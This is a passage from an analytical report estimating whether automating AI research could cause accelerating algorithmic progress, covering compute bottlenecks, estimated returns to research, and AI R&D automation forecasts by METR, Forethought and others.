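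A lab could also get better at running AI researchers without getting better at running experiments, or the reverse. If the two are complements, the slower improvement holds back the faster one. Explosive growth then requires lambda to exceed beta for both kinds of efficiency, unless ideas get easier to find.

### Why near-frontier experiments may not get cheaper

Suppose a lab has enough compute for ten experiments a year at the scale of its largest model, and then doubles A. It can now run 20 experiments a year at the previous level of capability. But if it trains its next model with as much compute as before, that model will be more capable, and the lab will still have enough compute for only ten experiments a year at the new level. The top row of the table describes this case, in which T and x are fixed in Whitfill and Wu's formula, N = x × E/T.

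The lab could avoid some of this by using less compute for its largest model. If A quadruples and the lab halves T, it can run twice as many near-frontier experiments, and the new model still has twice the effective training compute (A × T) of the old one. If the lab had kept T the same, the new model would have had four times as much.

Better extrapolation would also help. For d to equal 1, x has to double every time A doubles, so after a thousandfold improvement in algorithms, researchers would need to extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousand times smaller relative to the frontier run. They might manage this for many component changes, since these help about equally at every scale tested. They may not manage it for new architectures, especially if Josephson is right that the improvements that matter most at scale also take the most compute to find and confirm.

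No one has measured d. It could be higher for research on faster code than for research on reinforcement learning, and it could fall as labs use up the improvements they can test with little compute. But an estimate of d would help forecasters predict long-run growth more than a slightly better estimate of sigma would. If the return to research is 1.5, for example, the value of d needed for explosive growth is 1/3 or 1/2 in the two Cobb-Douglas columns and 2/3 for any sigma below 1.

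### Estimates of the return

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's 2025 paper on automating AI research, concluded that the feedback from better AI could overcome diminishing returns without any additional chips. In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated how large and fast an intelligence explosion driven by this feedback would be. Their median estimate was that each doubling of cognitive research input yields 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20%.

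Ho and Whitfill reached a less favourable result by allowing explicitly for compute. They first estimated returns from the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates were all above 1, but the ranges were wide and included values below it. They then made a second estimate for language models from OpenAI's records:

return = growth of A / (a × growth of compute + (1 − a) × growth of staff)

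If a is 0.67 and each year compute spending grows 3.7-fold, staff 2.3-fold and A threefold, the return is 0.96, calculated from the logarithms of these growth factors. If experimental compute then stops growing in a Cobb-Douglas model, only labour's third of the return remains, or about 0.32. The same adjustment lowers all their central estimates below 1.

This result also depends on d, which Ho and Whitfill implicitly set to 0. The adjustment would cut the returns by a third instead of two thirds if d were 1/2, and would not cut them at all if d were 1.

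Errors in the inputs could bias the estimated return in either direction. OpenAI's compute spending understates the growth in its computing power, because chips also got cheaper. At the 1.3-fold yearly improvement in computing power per dollar that Barnett used, the return before the adjustment falls from 0.96 to about 0.83. But OpenAI also used ideas from universities, where research inputs probably grew more slowly, and including those inputs would raise the estimate. Ho and Whitfill add that reasoning models may have sped up algorithmic progress, which an average growth rate would not show.

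They also doubt that Jones's equation applies to such an extreme case. The equation implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly, even though training runs take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Even if the return is below the threshold, automation could produce several years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year. Suppose A was growing threefold a year before automation, and automation immediately makes progress eight times as fast (Forethought's median estimate). With a lambda of 0.6, a beta of 0.5 and equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas model, each further doubling of A takes 15% longer than the last. The first year would produce about 4.6 years' worth of progress at the old rate. If automation initially only doubled the pace, the first year would produce about 1.7 years' worth. Over one year, the size of the initial jump therefore matters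 more than whether progress later accelerates.

Nathan Lambert doubts that better models will remove the limits on research. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he describes AI as getting better at many tasks instead of becoming superhuman at a few. He expects models to write code and find bugs far better than people do, but he expects the constraints on software development to stay largely the same. In this report's terms, labour would grow a lot without much increase in the supply of experiments. METR estimates that Anthropic's development roughly doubled in pace, but nearly all the ceilings considered so far are higher than twofold, so the estimate doesn't show whether better models can remove the limits.

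Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 were also cautious. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

### What one point on a capability index is worth

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the whole feedback loop. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Acceleration sustains itself if

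return to research × gain in effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln A > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because A and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. Across existing models, ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of ln(training compute), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. If each ECI point then raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, that is enough to produce the next point.

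With these numbers, doubling A raises ECI by 4.5 points. At the threshold, those 4.5 points double research effort, which doubles A again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive. (The 15% comes from a calculation in logarithms. The exact figure, with compounding, is nearer to 17%.)

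Cunningham and colleagues use Claude 3.7 Sonnet as their baseline, starting in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff survey suggests, productivity rose about 9% per point. Doubling A would then multiply effort by only 1.48, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56, below the threshold of 1.

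For a lab with fixed experimental compute, 9% is too high, because the survey measured researchers' output and, as Cunningham and colleagues note, labour is only part of research effort. A fourfold increase in researchers' output raises effort by about 5% per point with Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, and by about 3% with an exponent of 1/3.

Other reasonable changes to the inputs can move the result to either side of the threshold.

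| Change to the published calculation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Labour exponent of 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Labour exponent of 1/3 | 0.19 |
| Researchers' output up 2.5-fold, Kwa's central estimate | 0.37 |
| Research effort growing fivefold a year | 0.38 |
| A growing tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess | 1.18 |
| All of the fourfold gain in the last eight ECI points | 1.13 |

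The gain in effort per point is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, and they expect it to rise as models improve, so the recent gain per point could be much larger than the average over 16 points. The inputs also cover different models, since the survey asked about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

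Their figure for growth in research effort is also partly an assumption. They have estimates for the growth of staff and chips, but none for how much labs spend on running AI researchers, so they leave that input out. The figure for A comes from a 2024 estimate of progress in pretraining alone. The 6.5 is better measured, but it depends on treating better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, which is wrong for algorithms whose benefits depend on scale.

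Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the gain in effort per point, which is to multiply the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers by a measure of how much each one's work improves as models get better. Their values for that measure run from 0.15 to 0.3. If AI researchers accounted for 5% of spending, one ECI point would add only 0.75% to 1.5% to research effort. Even with a value of 0.3, AI researchers would have to account for about half of spending for the gain to meet the threshold. This estimate is far below 9%, perhaps because the survey exaggerates the gain, because labs run fewer AI researchers than they should, or because the 0.15 to 0.3 range, which relies on a 2023 study, is out of date.

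In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A loop below the threshold would also matter, because if its strength stayed at 0.56 while human effort kept growing steadily, A would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback.

Even if the threshold is crossed, the acceleration may not last. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient reduces total compute by just under half, so A doesn't quite double. Further gains in that process then add almost nothing to A until AI also learns to improve the other one. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

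### Forecasts in which compute keeps growing

Better algorithms can also loosen the compute limit by helping companies buy more chips. More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for experiments and larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues say that individual companies already benefit from this feedback, and that it could sustain an acceleration even if the algorithmic loop were too weak to do so alone. This feedback is slower than the algorithmic loop because chips and data centres take time to build, and local opposition can block construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

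Most forecasts of when AI will automate its own development assume that compute keeps growing. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, Kwa replaces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model with eight. In the notation used here, research effort is

F = E^a × [L/(1 − f)]^(1 − a)

L is human labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that automated tasks never hold up research, so people can concentrate on the rest. Automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each remaining task, and automating 99% increases it a hundredfold. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective training compute grows, and raising it from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

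Kwa sets labour's weight between 0.12 and 0.35, lambda between 0.8 and 1, and beta between 0.3 and 1, and calls these educated guesses. In his simulations, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, doubles in a year around 2030, and grows more slowly after that. With A growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

In these simulations, labour's weight has little effect on the date because labour and compute both grow quickly. It would have a large effect if compute were fixed. The ratio of effective labour to compute also changes only 10- to 100-fold over the forecast, so Kwa thinks that treating the two as mild complements, instead of using Cobb-Douglas, would change little.

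METR doesn't report what happens if compute stops growing, but one can calculate it from the equations. With each parameter in the middle of its range and compute growing as Kwa assumes, AI reaches 99% automation in about 2033. If experimental compute stays at its January 2026 level while training compute keeps growing, AI reaches 99% in about 2039. If both stay fixed, automation is still below 95% in 2100, even though the human workforce keeps growing by 10% a year.

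That last result is not robust. With every parameter at the end of its range that favours fast automation, AI reaches 99% in about four years even if all compute stays fixed. The model also ignores the possibility that AI systems might become much better than people at choosing experiments, so it may understate what a lab could do without more chips. But the comparison shows that the 2032 forecast isn't evidence that research labour alone would automate AI development. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless someone deliberately slows progress or it "hits a wall". His description of that wall includes slower growth in compute and human labour from about 2030.

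In the AI Futures Model, progress depends less on continued growth in compute, because AI systems can also speed up research by choosing experiments better. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's estimates differ on whether better choices alone would keep progress accelerating.

Kwa built his simpler model partly because the AI Futures Model's dates also depend heavily on whether each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete takes less progress than the last. Changing the parameter for this assumption can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model avoids that parameter, but its forecast then depends mainly on steady growth in compute.
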